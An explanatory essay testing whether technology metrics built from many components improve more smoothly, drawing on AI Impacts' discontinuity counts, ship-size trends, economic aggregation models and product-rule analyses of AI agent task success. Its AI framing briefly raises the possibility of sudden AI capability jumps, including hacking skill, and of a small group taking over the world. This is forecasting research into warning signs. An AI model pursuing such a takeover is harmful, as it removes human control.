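# Do technology metrics that combine many components improve more smoothly?

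## The hypothesis and how smoothness is measured

A technology metric is a number that people use to track how good a technology is, such as the longest span of any bridge, the price of a watt of solar power, or an AI system's score on a test. The hypothesis is that metrics with many components improve gradually, while metrics that rest on one or a few components jump. An aggregate metric combines many components, which can be parts, process steps, skills or tasks, each with its own pace of improvement. For example, the cost of building a power plant depends on turbines, concrete, wages, interest and much else, and most inventions affect only part of it. A record metric reports only the best value reached so far. One example is the warmest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries current without resistance). It depends on one material, so a single lucky discovery can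 raise it suddenly.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, raised the hypothesis as an open question in an April 2020 post about historical trends: "Are trends more continuous as they depend on more 'parts'?" (Grace, 2020). Her example was the maximum energy density of fuel, the maximum power of an engine and the maximum speed of a car. An engine's power depends on the fuel but also on metals, cooling and design, and a car's speed depends on the engine but also on tyres, gearing and body shape. If the hypothesis is right, fuel energy density should be the jumpiest of the three and car speed the smoothest. Grace thought this made intuitive sense, but noted that eight trends close to basic physics, where one would expect few parts, had not been especially jumpy.

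The next question on her list is similar but distinct: how does jumpiness relate to how specific a trend is? Her examples run from the fastest Volkswagen to the fastest car, the fastest means of transport and the fastest man-made object. A Volkswagen has about as many parts as any other car, so the number of components hardly changes between the first two examples, but the number of rivals that could take the record grows. An older AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, gave similar examples for cost. The researchers expected miles per dollar to change more abruptly for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and more abruptly for scooters than for transport as a whole.

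Grace suspected that the jumps in narrow trends would average out in a broad one, but she wasn't sure, and she had a counterexample. Suppose the altitude record for rockets climbs steadily, and the record for everything else starts higher and climbs steadily but more slowly. When rockets overtake, the overall record suddenly starts climbing faster, though neither narrow trend changed pace. Widening the class of technologies can therefore add a kink to a smooth metric. Adding components to a metric is different from adding competing technologies, so evidence about one shouldn't count as evidence about the other.

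Most people who ask about this are interested in AI. AI Impacts began collecting cases of abrupt progress to judge whether AI might also progress abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) argues that advanced AI would be more likely to shift power, to arrive sooner than forecasters expect, and to be dangerous if it came in one large jump. It would then be less useful to study when current trends will reach human level, and more useful to study how to prepare or get a warning. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, wrote that a small group could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she thought it less likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) framed the issue as whether improvement beyond human level will be "observable in time to respond".

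The hypothesis bears on this because general competence seems to have many components. If metrics with many components improve smoothly, a measure of general competence should give some warning. But a single skill, such as breaking into computers, could improve suddenly while an average over all skills barely changes, and that skill might be the one that matters.

The argument over AI goes back to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts. Hanson doubted that an AI could improve so quickly because, as he recalled in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he thought innovation was rarely that "lumpy". Lumpiness is his word for how much of total progress comes from a few big advances rather than many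 small ones.

### Counting a jump in years

To test any of this one needs a way to tell a jump from ordinary progress. AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it puts a metric well ahead of its past trend, and counts the lead in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its own worked example is a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

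discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

If a trend grows by a constant percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms. If the metric had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at 600, the step to 800 would equal about 86 years of growth, and the discontinuity would be about 81 years.

The researchers ignored leads of less than ten years, called those between ten and a hundred "moderate", and called those of a hundred years or more "large". The example above falls just short of large. Sparse or noisy data produce many apparent leads, because different trend lines fit them about equally well. So someone on the project also judged, case by case, whether each advance fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. The project calls the ones that did "robust" discontinuities and acknowledges that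 this judgment is subjective.

As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the subtraction at the end of the formula means that a metric that stands still for a hundred years and then makes all of the expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero. A record metric can therefore rise in steps and still contain no discontinuities, provided that each step only brings it back up to the old trend line. Counting discontinuities tests only for jumps above the trend, which is narrower than smoothness in the everyday sense. Lumpiness, the share of total progress that came from the biggest steps, is a better measure of how much progress came in steps.

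Dividing by the past rate matters as well. If the metric in the example had been rising by 20 units a year instead of 2, the same jump from 600 to 800 would be ten years of progress in five, a lead too small to report. Fast metrics therefore hardly ever show the large discontinuities that slow metrics easily produce. AI metrics are fast, so analysts who measure them this way count in months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI considered that a big jump. It is far less than ten years, but the trend was little more than a year old.

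### Level, growth rate and speed

People use "discontinuous" for at least three things that can occur separately: a jump in level, a lasting change in the growth rate, and growth that is merely very fast.

Land speed records show a change in rate with hardly any jump. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it measured the records against a single straight line, though it found four of 12 to 25 years when it used several straight lines. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 is the opposite case, a jump in level with no speed-up afterwards. It was far bigger than any earlier ship, and about forty years passed before anyone built a longer one. The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 showed both changes in 1987. It put the temperature record 140 years ahead of trend, and the record's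 rate of increase then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

The counting rules somewhat blur the distinction between the first two. When progress speeds up, AI Impacts does not accept the new pace as the trend until the third point. It can therefore count a lasting change in growth rate as one or two discontinuities before treating equally fast progress as normal.

A metric can grow fast without any discontinuity. One that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade without departing from its trend. Arguments about AI "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to a world that AI has transformed, most often get confused here, because participants define its speed differently. AI Impacts describes two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines speed by duration, so a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes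 to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines it by economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubled in four years would be growing at a historically unprecedented rate, but Christiano would still call that takeoff slow. So a perfectly smooth curve for AI would mean that the next point is predictable from the earlier ones, but not that there is time to do anything about it.

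### The Great Eastern and the choice of trend

The ship Great Eastern shows how much every figure in years depends on the assumed past trend. By Grace's account, it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship.

There is no long series for the size of all ships, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. This is reasonable because the Persia, the largest ship in the world only three years before the Great Eastern, was just slightly bigger than the biggest warships, so the trend for all ships can't have been much steeper than the navy's. The study measured size by builder's old measurement, a historical estimate of cargo capacity from a ship's length and breadth, and by displacement, the ship's weight. The Great Eastern was 22,990 tons by the first measure and 32,160 by the second.

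If the past trend is assumed to be exponential, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of it on capacity and 407 years ahead on displacement. A linear trend puts the ship even further ahead. The navy's Royal Sovereign of 1701 measured 1,883 tons and its Duke of Wellington of 1852 measured 3,759, a gain of about 12 tons a year. At that rate, the Great Eastern's extra 19,000 tons would have taken more than 1,500 years.

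The navy's records did not really follow either curve. They accelerated, and a hyperbola fits them well. When 1 divided by the cube of the record tonnage is plotted against the year, the points fall along a roughly straight line that reaches zero, meaning a ship of infinite size, in about 1869. On this trend a ship of any size is due by then, so a ship from 1858 can be at most about 11 years early. The Great Eastern was 11 years early on capacity, and 13 on displacement, where the curve reaches infinity slightly later. Both figures are about the maximum possible. A ship ten times as large would have scored practically the same, so they give almost no information about how unusual the Great Eastern was.

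Fitting a hyperbola also removes the navy's own discontinuities, whereas an exponential gives eleven in capacity alone. This doesn't show that the jumps came from fitting the wrong curve, because the hyperbola implied arbitrarily large ships in 1869 and so was bound to fail within a few years. AI Impacts assumes that trends are linear or exponential unless they very clearly aren't, and does not look for better-fitting curves. That seems the right policy for a survey, since a flexible enough curve will make nearly any series smooth after the fact. But the figure of "about 400 years" therefore depends on the choice of curve. The comparison with earlier ships, at five times their weight, needs no curve and is more reliable.

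A different metric changes the answer again. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere considered the Great Eastern, a passenger ship not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and found that it took 41 years for another ship to exceed its length. He also found that the choice of curve affects the results for the time it takes to travel around the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year ahead of trend if one extrapolates the time itself, and 27.5 years ahead if one extrapolates its logarithm. Extrapolating the time itself would soon have predicted negative travel times.

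A comparison of, say, fuel energy density with car speed is therefore a fair test of the hypothesis only if the same rule, chosen beforehand, determines the curve for both.

### How components combine

"Depends on many parts" can mean several things, and the effect of one good advance differs among them. A sum adds up the components, as when the cost of a power plant includes both turbines and concrete. An average gives each item a small share of the total, as in a benchmark score covering hundreds of tasks. A best-of rule counts only the top value, as in the superconductor record and Grace's ladder from the fastest Volkswagen upwards. An all-needed rule gives no credit until every component is in place. A reader commenting under Hanson's post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* gives the first nuclear bomb as an example, because the many small improvements added nothing to the explosive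 yield until they came together. Grace's other ladder, from fuel to engine to car, mixes these rules, since a car can't move without fuel but is only slightly slower with slightly worse tyres.

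## How sums, averages, maxima and chains of steps respond to one advance

In the simplest case, a product's cost is the sum of the costs of its parts. If N parts cost the same and an inventor halves the cost of one, the total falls by 50% when N is 1, 5% when N is 10 and 0.5% when N is 100. The percentage fall equals the part's share of the total cost times the percentage cut in its cost, so the number of parts matters only through the shares. Halving the cost of a part that makes up 60% of the total cuts the total by 30%, whether the rest is one part or a thousand.

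If one part makes up 60% of a total cost, the total would fall by only 60% even if that part became free. Each halving of the part's cost also reduces the total by less than the last, from 100 to 70, then 55, then 47.5, because the part makes up less and less of what remains. The unimproved parts come to make up most of the cost and limit further reductions. There is no such limit when the goal is to raise a total. If ten mines each produce a ton a day and one of them raises its output a thousandfold, the total goes from 10 tons to 1,009. Adding up components therefore limits sudden improvements much more in costs than in output.

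Shares are harder to work out when components feed into each other. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) uses Charles Hulten's 1978 result that an economy's productivity growth equals the sum of its firms' productivity growth rates, each multiplied by the firm's sales as a fraction of GDP. These fractions add up to more than 1 because firms sell to each other as well as to consumers. By the same reasoning, cheaper steel lowers the cost of a power plant through the turbines and cranes as well as through the steel the builder buys directly.

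### Averages and the common factor

When N components are weighted equally, a jump in one moves their average by 1/N of the jump. Usually all the components change at once, though, and the smoothness of the average depends on how much their changes cancel out. If the components' yearly changes are independent and have the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, then the standard deviation of the average's yearly change is 1/√N times that of one component. Averaging ten components leaves 32% of the spread, and averaging a hundred leaves 10%.

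Correlation puts a floor under this. Write σ for the standard deviation of one component and ρ for the correlation between any two, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook chapter *Random Forests*, which deals with averaging the predictions of many statistical models, gives the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average:

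variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N

As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same, so the spread never falls below √ρ times that of one component. With ρ = 0.25, ten components leave 57% of the spread, a hundred leave 51%, and infinitely many leave 50%, the same as four independent components. With a correlation of only 0.05, no number of components can smooth better than twenty independent ones.

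Components usually move together because of a common factor, a cause that improves many of them at once. When a company releases a new AI model, scores on hundreds of tasks can change on the same day, and averaging over the tasks removes only the variation specific to each task. A common factor doesn't by itself produce jumps, because if it improves steadily, so does the average.

A single component can also be the common factor that moves the others. Gabaix describes a model he built with Vasco Carvalho in which every shock starts in one firm and spreads to others through demand. A statistician studying that economy would attribute over 90% of the variation in output to firms moving together. So a part that many others depend on can make them all jump, however many there are.

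### What averaging does to a jump counted in years

Averaging can hide a jump when jumps are measured in years of past progress. If a component that has gained 1 unit a year suddenly gains 50, it jumps 50 years ahead. In an average with nine others that also gain 1 unit a year, the same jump adds 5 units. The average has also been rising by 1 unit a year, so it moves only 5 years ahead, which is too small a lead for AI Impacts to count.

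But if the other nine components stand still, the average has been rising by only 0.1 units a year, and the 5-unit jump again equals 50 years of progress, because averaging divides both the jump and the trend by ten. If the other nine had each been gaining 10 units a year, the jump would equal about half a year of progress. By this measure, progress in the other components dilutes the jump, so adding components that never improve has no effect.

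An average also jumps more often than any one of its components. If each of the ten components jumps by 50 units once a century, at different times, the average jumps by 5 units about once a decade. Suppose each component also gains 1 unit in every ordinary year, for a total of about 150 units in a century. Jumps then account for about a third of all progress, both in each component and in the average. Averaging reduces lumpiness in the sense that the biggest single step is a smaller share of the century's progress, about a thirtieth for the average compared with a third for a component.

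### When a few components are very large

The 1/√N rule assumes components of similar size. Macroeconomists long relied on it to argue that events inside single firms can't matter for a whole economy. Gabaix calculates that if a million equal firms each had output that fluctuated by about 12% a year, independent shocks to them would make GDP fluctuate by 0.012% a year. Actual GDP fluctuates by about 1%.

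Firms are very unequal in size, though. In US census data, their sizes come close to Zipf's law, under which the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size. For example, half as many firms exceed 2,000 employees as exceed 1,000. Gabaix proves that under Zipf's law, GDP fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1 divided by the logarithm of N, the number of firms. Going from a million firms to a trillion would cut the fluctuations a thousandfold if firms were equal, but only by about half under Zipf's law. In his simulations with a million firms, GDP fluctuates by 1.4% a year, compared with 0.012% if the firms were equal.

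A sum improves as smoothly as one with N equal components, where N is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the actual components' shares. For example, a cost with one part of 60% and forty parts of 1% has 41 parts but is about as jumpy as one with 2.7 equal parts.

Gabaix tested the idea on real data by adding up the shocks to the 100 largest US firms, weighted by size. These shocks explained about a third of the year-to-year variation in GDP growth, though he calls this evidence tentative. Changes in the wider economy also affect large firms, so he subtracted the average growth of large firms to remove that effect. This only works if economy-wide events affect firms similarly, or in ways that depend on their size.

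The result also bears on how to count components. The economists Horvath and Dupor had disagreed over a model with 36 sectors. Dupor objected that its fluctuations would be a tenth as large with a hundred times as many sectors. Gabaix answers that this is true if all the sectors are small, but not if a few dominate. Technology metrics have the same problem, since a car's engine could be listed as one part or several hundred. Listing more parts doesn't make a metric smoother if those parts improve together. Gabaix gives the example of Walmart, which could double its number of supermarkets without reducing its percentage fluctuations, because the new ones would do well or badly along with the rest of the company.

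Giving components equal shares doesn't ensure smooth improvement if the advances vary enormously in size. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) starts from a known result about sums of independent random numbers with a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common. When such a sum is exceptionally large, one number usually accounts for nearly all of it. Suppose the chance of an advance bigger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5. Then an average of 100 such components still makes a jump of any given large size a tenth as often as one component does. If the advances followed a normal curve, the average would practically never make a jump that is already rare for one component.

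A long calm record is weak evidence against large changes. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2017), in *Microeconomic Origins of Macroeconomic Tail Risks*, modelled an economy with unequal sectors. They found that GDP can closely follow a normal curve in ordinary times, while large downturns still occur at a rate quite different from what the curve implies.

### The best of several contenders

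Most advances don't move a record metric at all. Suppose an old technology stands at 100 units and gains 1 a year, while a newcomer stands at 40 and gains 5 a year. They meet after 15 years, at 115. From then on the record rises by 5 units a year instead of 1. The record bends sharply but doesn't jump, because both curves are continuous and equal when the newcomer takes over. The altitude record followed this pattern in Grace's example of rockets overtaking everything else.

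The record jumps only if something keeps the new technology from competing until it is already well ahead. Suppose it can't compete until it also reaches a minimum range or safety level, which it does in year 25. The old technology is then at 125 and the new one at 165, so the record jumps by 40 units, or 40 years of progress at the old rate. The jump equals the difference between the two rates, 4 units a year, times the 10 years for which the new technology was better but ineligible. If it had met the requirement in year 10, when it was still behind, the record would have started rising faster in year 15 without a jump. Aeroplanes were faster than ships before they had the range to cross the Atlantic, so the first non-stop flight set the speed record for the crossing far ahead of its trend.

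So two gradual trends can produce a sudden jump without any sudden invention. Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, makes a similar argument about innovation in general. He borrows the idea of speciation from biology and argues that the critical event is usually applying an existing technology to a new domain. The technology need not change much at that moment.

Some contenders don't improve at all. Each superconductor works only up to a fixed temperature, so the record can rise only in steps, when someone finds a better material. The size of the steps depends on how the candidates vary. Suppose their quality follows a power law, with the chance of exceeding x proportional to 1/x. Each new record then has an even chance of at least doubling the old one, no matter how many candidates people have already tried. But new records become rarer, since the thousandth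 candidate has a one in a thousand chance of being the best so far. If quality followed a normal curve instead, the proportional steps would shrink as the record rose.

### When every step has to work

An all-steps metric counts a task as successful only if every step succeeds. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Engineers use the same formula for machines that fail when any one part fails.

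| Accuracy per step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 20-step task | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| Success on a 100-step task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 37% |
| Average success over tasks of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps | 27% | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| Number of steps completed half the time | 3 | 7 | 14 | 69 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula used in the last row. If each step succeeds with probability p, the task length at which overall success falls to a rate s is ln(s) ÷ ln(p). Raising p by only four percentage points, from 95% to 99%, makes the achievable task about five times longer.

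The table exaggerates the last jump, because the error rate halves between the earlier columns but falls fivefold in the last. If errors keep halving, accuracy per step rises from 80% to 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, and success on the 20-step task rises from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. This is a steep but unbroken S-curve. Longer tasks follow nearly the same curve later, since a task with twice as many steps needs one more halving to reach the same success rate. For any long task, going from 10% to 90% success takes about four and a half halvings.

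With the same halvings, the average over the seven task lengths rises from 27% to 40%, 52%, 65% and 77%, almost a straight line. The lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each halving makes another one achievable. All seven tasks depend on the same factor, accuracy per step, but their average rises smoothly because they respond to it at different times. A test of only 100-step tasks would stay near zero for years and then climb. A test that marks an answer correct only if every character matches is also an all-steps metric.

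This arithmetic assumes that all steps improve together. An advance in just one step can matter far more. If a task has 20 steps, 19 with 99% accuracy and one with 5%, it succeeds 4% of the time. Raising the weak step to 99% lifts success to 82%, while the plain average of the 20 accuracies rises from 94% to 99%. With two weak steps, success starts at 0.2%, and fixing one brings it only to 4%. Fixing the second raises it to 82%, so the second fix accounts for nearly all the visible gain, even if both were equally hard.

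A chain of steps is more likely to succeed when its errors are correlated. If each step is 90% accurate and errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds 12% of the time. If all the errors fell in the same tenth of the attempts, the other 90% would succeed.

### Do AI systems fail like chains of independent steps?

As far as anyone has tested it, success on a chain of steps roughly follows the product rule pⁿ, where p is the chance of completing each step and n is the number of steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older language models on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps. The pⁿ curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden cliff in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, some strong models stayed near perfect up to a critical length and then collapsed more abruptly than the product rule allows.

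Accuracy is not constant within a run. Mittal found that it fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. These figures include steps taken after a model's first mistake, when the task was usually already lost. Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length by having models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, then editing the record of earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. More errors in the record made later mistakes likelier, except in models that reason before they answer. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and this decline makes long tasks harder than pⁿ implies. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. The product rule then predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but the model solved only 22.2%.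 The paper attributes the gap to errors that persist once made. Where one error already ruins the task, persistence can't lower success any further, so harder steps or fading accuracy in the longer tasks seem a likelier cause.

Data on longer, more realistic tasks seemed to point the other way. The evaluation organisation METR reports an AI system's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work a task requires. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a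 quarter.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and the rate fell for every model. On Hamilton's curve, going from 10% to 90% success on tasks of one length takes more than seven doublings of the time horizon, instead of the four and a half that the simple chain predicts. Progress on a set of such tasks would therefore be more gradual.

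That flatter curve can come entirely from averaging. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mix of easy and hard tasks of the same length can produce it even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. One attempt per task can't show whether averaging is the cause, but repeated attempts can help. If a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. This suggests that single tasks go from failure to success more abruptly than METR's curves do, though attempts launched together may also fail for the same accidental reasons.

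Zhao used attempts from separate batches to avoid that problem and found evidence against a falling failure rate for five leading models in METR's first data release. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. The first result could mean that failures become more likely as a task goes on, or that human working time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

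### When the hypothesis holds

The arithmetic supports the hypothesis for metrics that add up many components of similar size, if those components change largely independently and are all improving. Each condition can fail while the others hold. One or two items may dominate the cost of a power plant. A benchmark average gives every task the same small weight, but a new model can raise hundreds of scores at once. Components are also not independent if engineers can't improve one without redesigning others. And if only one component of a total is improving, a jump in that component puts the total as many years ahead of its trend as it puts the component ahead of its own.

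Grace's example of a smooth metric, the speed of the fastest car, fits these conditions poorly because it is a maximum over all cars, not a sum. The average price of a car fits them much better, so the arithmetic gives more reason to expect smooth progress in average prices than in speed records.

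## Models of technologies built from interacting parts

Sums and averages take each component's progress as given. Since the 1970s, several researchers have instead modelled how components improve, treating innovation as trial and error. One of these models also covers parts that affect each other, as when a stronger engine needs a different gearbox. In that model, the smoothness of progress depends on how many parts hold the technology back equally, which can be far fewer than its total number of parts.

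### One part and random search

Performance curves plot a technology's cost or performance against time, production or effort. For many products, the cost per unit falls by roughly the same percentage, typically 20%, each time the total number ever made doubles. At that rate, the 200th unit costs about 80% as much as the 100th. In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), the economist John Muth showed that random search among a fixed set of possibilities would produce such a curve.

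In the simplest version, a product has one part, and its cost starts at 1. On each attempt, an inventor draws a new cost at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and keeps it only if it is lower than the current one. After t attempts, the cost is the lowest of the t draws, which on average is 1/(1+t). The average is a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99.

Progress slows because each improvement makes the next one less likely. If the current cost is c, the chance that the next draw beats it is also c, and a draw that beats it averages c/2. On average, each success therefore halves both the cost and the chance that the next draw will succeed.

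The average cost over many runs falls smoothly, but the cost in any single run stays flat between sudden drops. Between the 1,000th and the 2,000th attempt, the average cost halves. But the best of 2,000 random draws is as likely to come in the first thousand as in the second, so half of the runs don't improve at all. In the other half, the average cost falls by about two-thirds. A run of a million attempts contains only about 14 improvements. Muth counted this irregularity in favour of his theory because real improvements are irregular too, although averaging over many factories can smooth it out.

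### Parts that affect each other

In *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (2000), the economist Philip Auerswald, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and two co-authors extended the idea to products with many parts. They represented a product by its "recipe", the complete description of the engineering process behind it. In the model, replacing one component of a recipe also changes the costs of the components it interacts with. For well-chosen settings, the simulated cost curves matched real ones.

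That model had six parameters, too many for a pen-and-paper solution. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues eliminated four of them in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009; journal version 2011). As one simplification, they gave every component an unlimited number of possible versions, so there are always improvements left to find.

In their model, a technology has n components, which can be physical parts or steps in a process, and its total cost is the sum of their costs. One such step might be moving a box across a room, which a factory could do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. A square table, which engineers call a design structure matrix, records which components affect which others. Every component affects at least itself. An attempt at innovation has four steps:

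1. Pick a component at random.
2. Look up the group of components that it affects, including itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the group.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the group's old total. Otherwise keep all the old costs.

A component can therefore become more expensive, as long as the group's total cost falls. If every component affects only itself, the model is Muth's process running separately in each one.

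### What determines the speed

Large groups of components are much harder to improve than small ones. Suppose every component now costs 0.1, and new costs are drawn at random from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. A component that affects only itself improves on one attempt in ten. If it also affects three others, the four new costs must add up to less than 0.4, which happens about once in 940 attempts. When all costs have halved to 0.05, the odds fall to one in 20 for the single component and one in 15,000 for the group of four.

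McNerney and his co-authors derived what this does to the total cost in the long run. It falls as a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd*))

The first quantity in the exponent, γ (gamma), measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The chance that a random draw has a cost below some low value c is proportional to c^γ. Halving c therefore halves the chance if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

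The second quantity, d*, is the design complexity. A component can improve when the inventor picks it or another component that affects it, and the easiest route is the one that changes the fewest components at once. Suppose a new gearbox affects three other parts, while a new engine affects only the gearbox. Changing the gearbox directly involves four parts, but changing the engine involves only two, so the gearbox's number is 2. The design complexity is the highest such number among all the components. The component with the highest number is the bottleneck, because it improves most slowly and eventually makes up nearly all of the cost.

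If γd* is 3, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, a fall of about 20%, which is typical of real products. Halving the cost then takes eight times as many attempts, compared with twice as many if γd* is 1. The agreement with the typical figure is weak evidence for the model, because nobody has measured γ independently and one could match any rate of progress by choosing a suitable γ.

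The number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent. Having more components only delays the start of the steady decline, because the attempts are spread over more of them. So in this model a technology with a thousand independent parts improves at the same long-run rate as one with ten.

### What determines the smoothness

McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs 50,000 times each to see how much single runs differ from the average. All three had seven components and γ = 1, and they differed only in which components affected which others.

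| Components tied as worst bottleneck | Design complexity d* | Cost fall per doubling of attempts | Typical single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 29% | Steady decline |
| 2 | 4 | 16% | In between |
| 1 | 4 | 16% | Long pauses and large drops |

In the design with four tied bottlenecks, all four improve at the same average rate, so they keep making up comparable shares of the cost. Good and bad luck partly cancel out among them, and the total stays close to its average path. In the design with one bottleneck, the slowest component can improve only as part of a group of four, while the next slowest needs a group of only two. The slowest component comes to dominate the total cost, so the total changes only when that component's cost does.

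The steady design also improves fastest, so comparing it with the other two doesn't separate smoothness from speed. The designs with one and two bottlenecks make a cleaner comparison because they have the same design complexity and long-run rate of improvement. The one with two bottlenecks improves more smoothly.

A lone bottleneck's cost falls in large steps because of the rule for accepting changes. When an attempt on a group of four components succeeds, each ends up, on average, with a fifth of the group's old total cost. If the bottleneck made up nearly all of that total, its cost falls by about 80%. The other three become more expensive, so the total at first falls by only about a fifth. But those three can improve in smaller groups, and most of the remaining gain follows fairly soon. After the first success, the bottleneck's cost is so low that its next success is hundreds of times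 less likely.

Runs with the highest costs settle early onto the straight line that the formula predicts, while runs with the lowest costs can take much longer. After a large drop in the bottleneck's cost, progress follows the faster rate of the next-slowest component until the bottleneck dominates again. Two technologies with identical designs can therefore have very different costs at the same date, just because one got its big drop earlier.

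Measuring these drops in years requires an assumption about how quickly attempts accumulate. If their total doubles every three years, with d* at 4 and γ at 1, cost falls by about 5.6% a year in the long run, and a fivefold fall equals about 28 years of progress. After a five-year pause, such a fall would put the technology 23 years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts would call a moderate discontinuity. After a 28-year pause, it would only bring the cost back to the trend. The model produces both outcomes, and departures from the trend in either direction are larger when there are fewer tied bottlenecks.

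### More parts or more links

A technology can be complex because it has many parts or because its parts are tightly linked. More parts can make progress smoother, while more links between parts make it slower.

At one extreme, each component in a seven-component design affects only itself, so doubling the number of attempts halves the cost, and the chance that no component improves during that doubling is less than 1%. At the other extreme, every change affects all seven components, so the cost falls by only about 9% per doubling, and half of all runs don't improve at all during a doubling, as with Muth's single part.

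Yet all seven components are tied as bottlenecks in both designs. McNerney and colleagues found that runs stay closer to the average when more components are tied. This holds for the fully linked design too, because a success there lowers the total by only about an eighth, but the design still has long pauses. The number of tied bottlenecks therefore indicates how far a technology is likely to stray from its trend, but not how often it improves. The fully linked design looks jumpy if judged by the number of years in which its record stood still, but smooth if judged by the size of its drops.

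The effect of adding a component depends on how hard it is to improve and whether it affects the others. If it doesn't affect the others and is about as hard to improve as the hardest existing one, progress becomes smoother and the long-run rate stays the same. If it improves easily, it soon makes up a negligible part of the cost and changes little. If it is harder to improve than everything else, it becomes the only bottleneck, and progress becomes slower and less smooth. In Grace's example, a car has more components than its engine, but it would improve less smoothly than the engine if one hard-to-improve part outside the engine came to dominate its cost.

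In this model, metrics with many components therefore improve more smoothly if the components are similar to each other. When every component affects the same number of others, every component is equally a bottleneck. When some components are harder to improve than others, the number of components can be misleading. Cost breakdowns of real products, such as solar modules and power plants, can show whether one component dominates.

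### Evidence on speed

In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017), Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee, engineers at MIT, tested whether interactions between components slow improvement by comparing 27 technologies whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They used the model in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), which converts improvement per attempt into improvement per year. In that model, usable ideas accumulate exponentially across science and engineering, and a technology's annual rate of improvement is inversely proportional to the average number of components that a change affects.

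Basnet and Magee used patents to measure interactions. Collecting the design matrix of each technology would have required long interviews with its engineers, and only one public matrix seemed to exist for a technology with a known rate of improvement. Two readers went through 60 patents on batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar power and CT scanners, looking for descriptions of one part or function interfering with another. They listed 30 words that tended to appear in such passages, then discarded most of them as too rare, too specific or too ambiguous. They dropped "problem", for example, because in over 40% of cases it only meant that something needed improving.

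Six keywords or word stems remained: prevent, undesirable, requirement, fail, disadvantage and overcome. The researchers counted them in the opening sections of about 100 highly cited patents for each technology and divided the counts by the total number of words. Aircraft and power transmission had the highest normalized counts, and CT scanners and superconductors the lowest.

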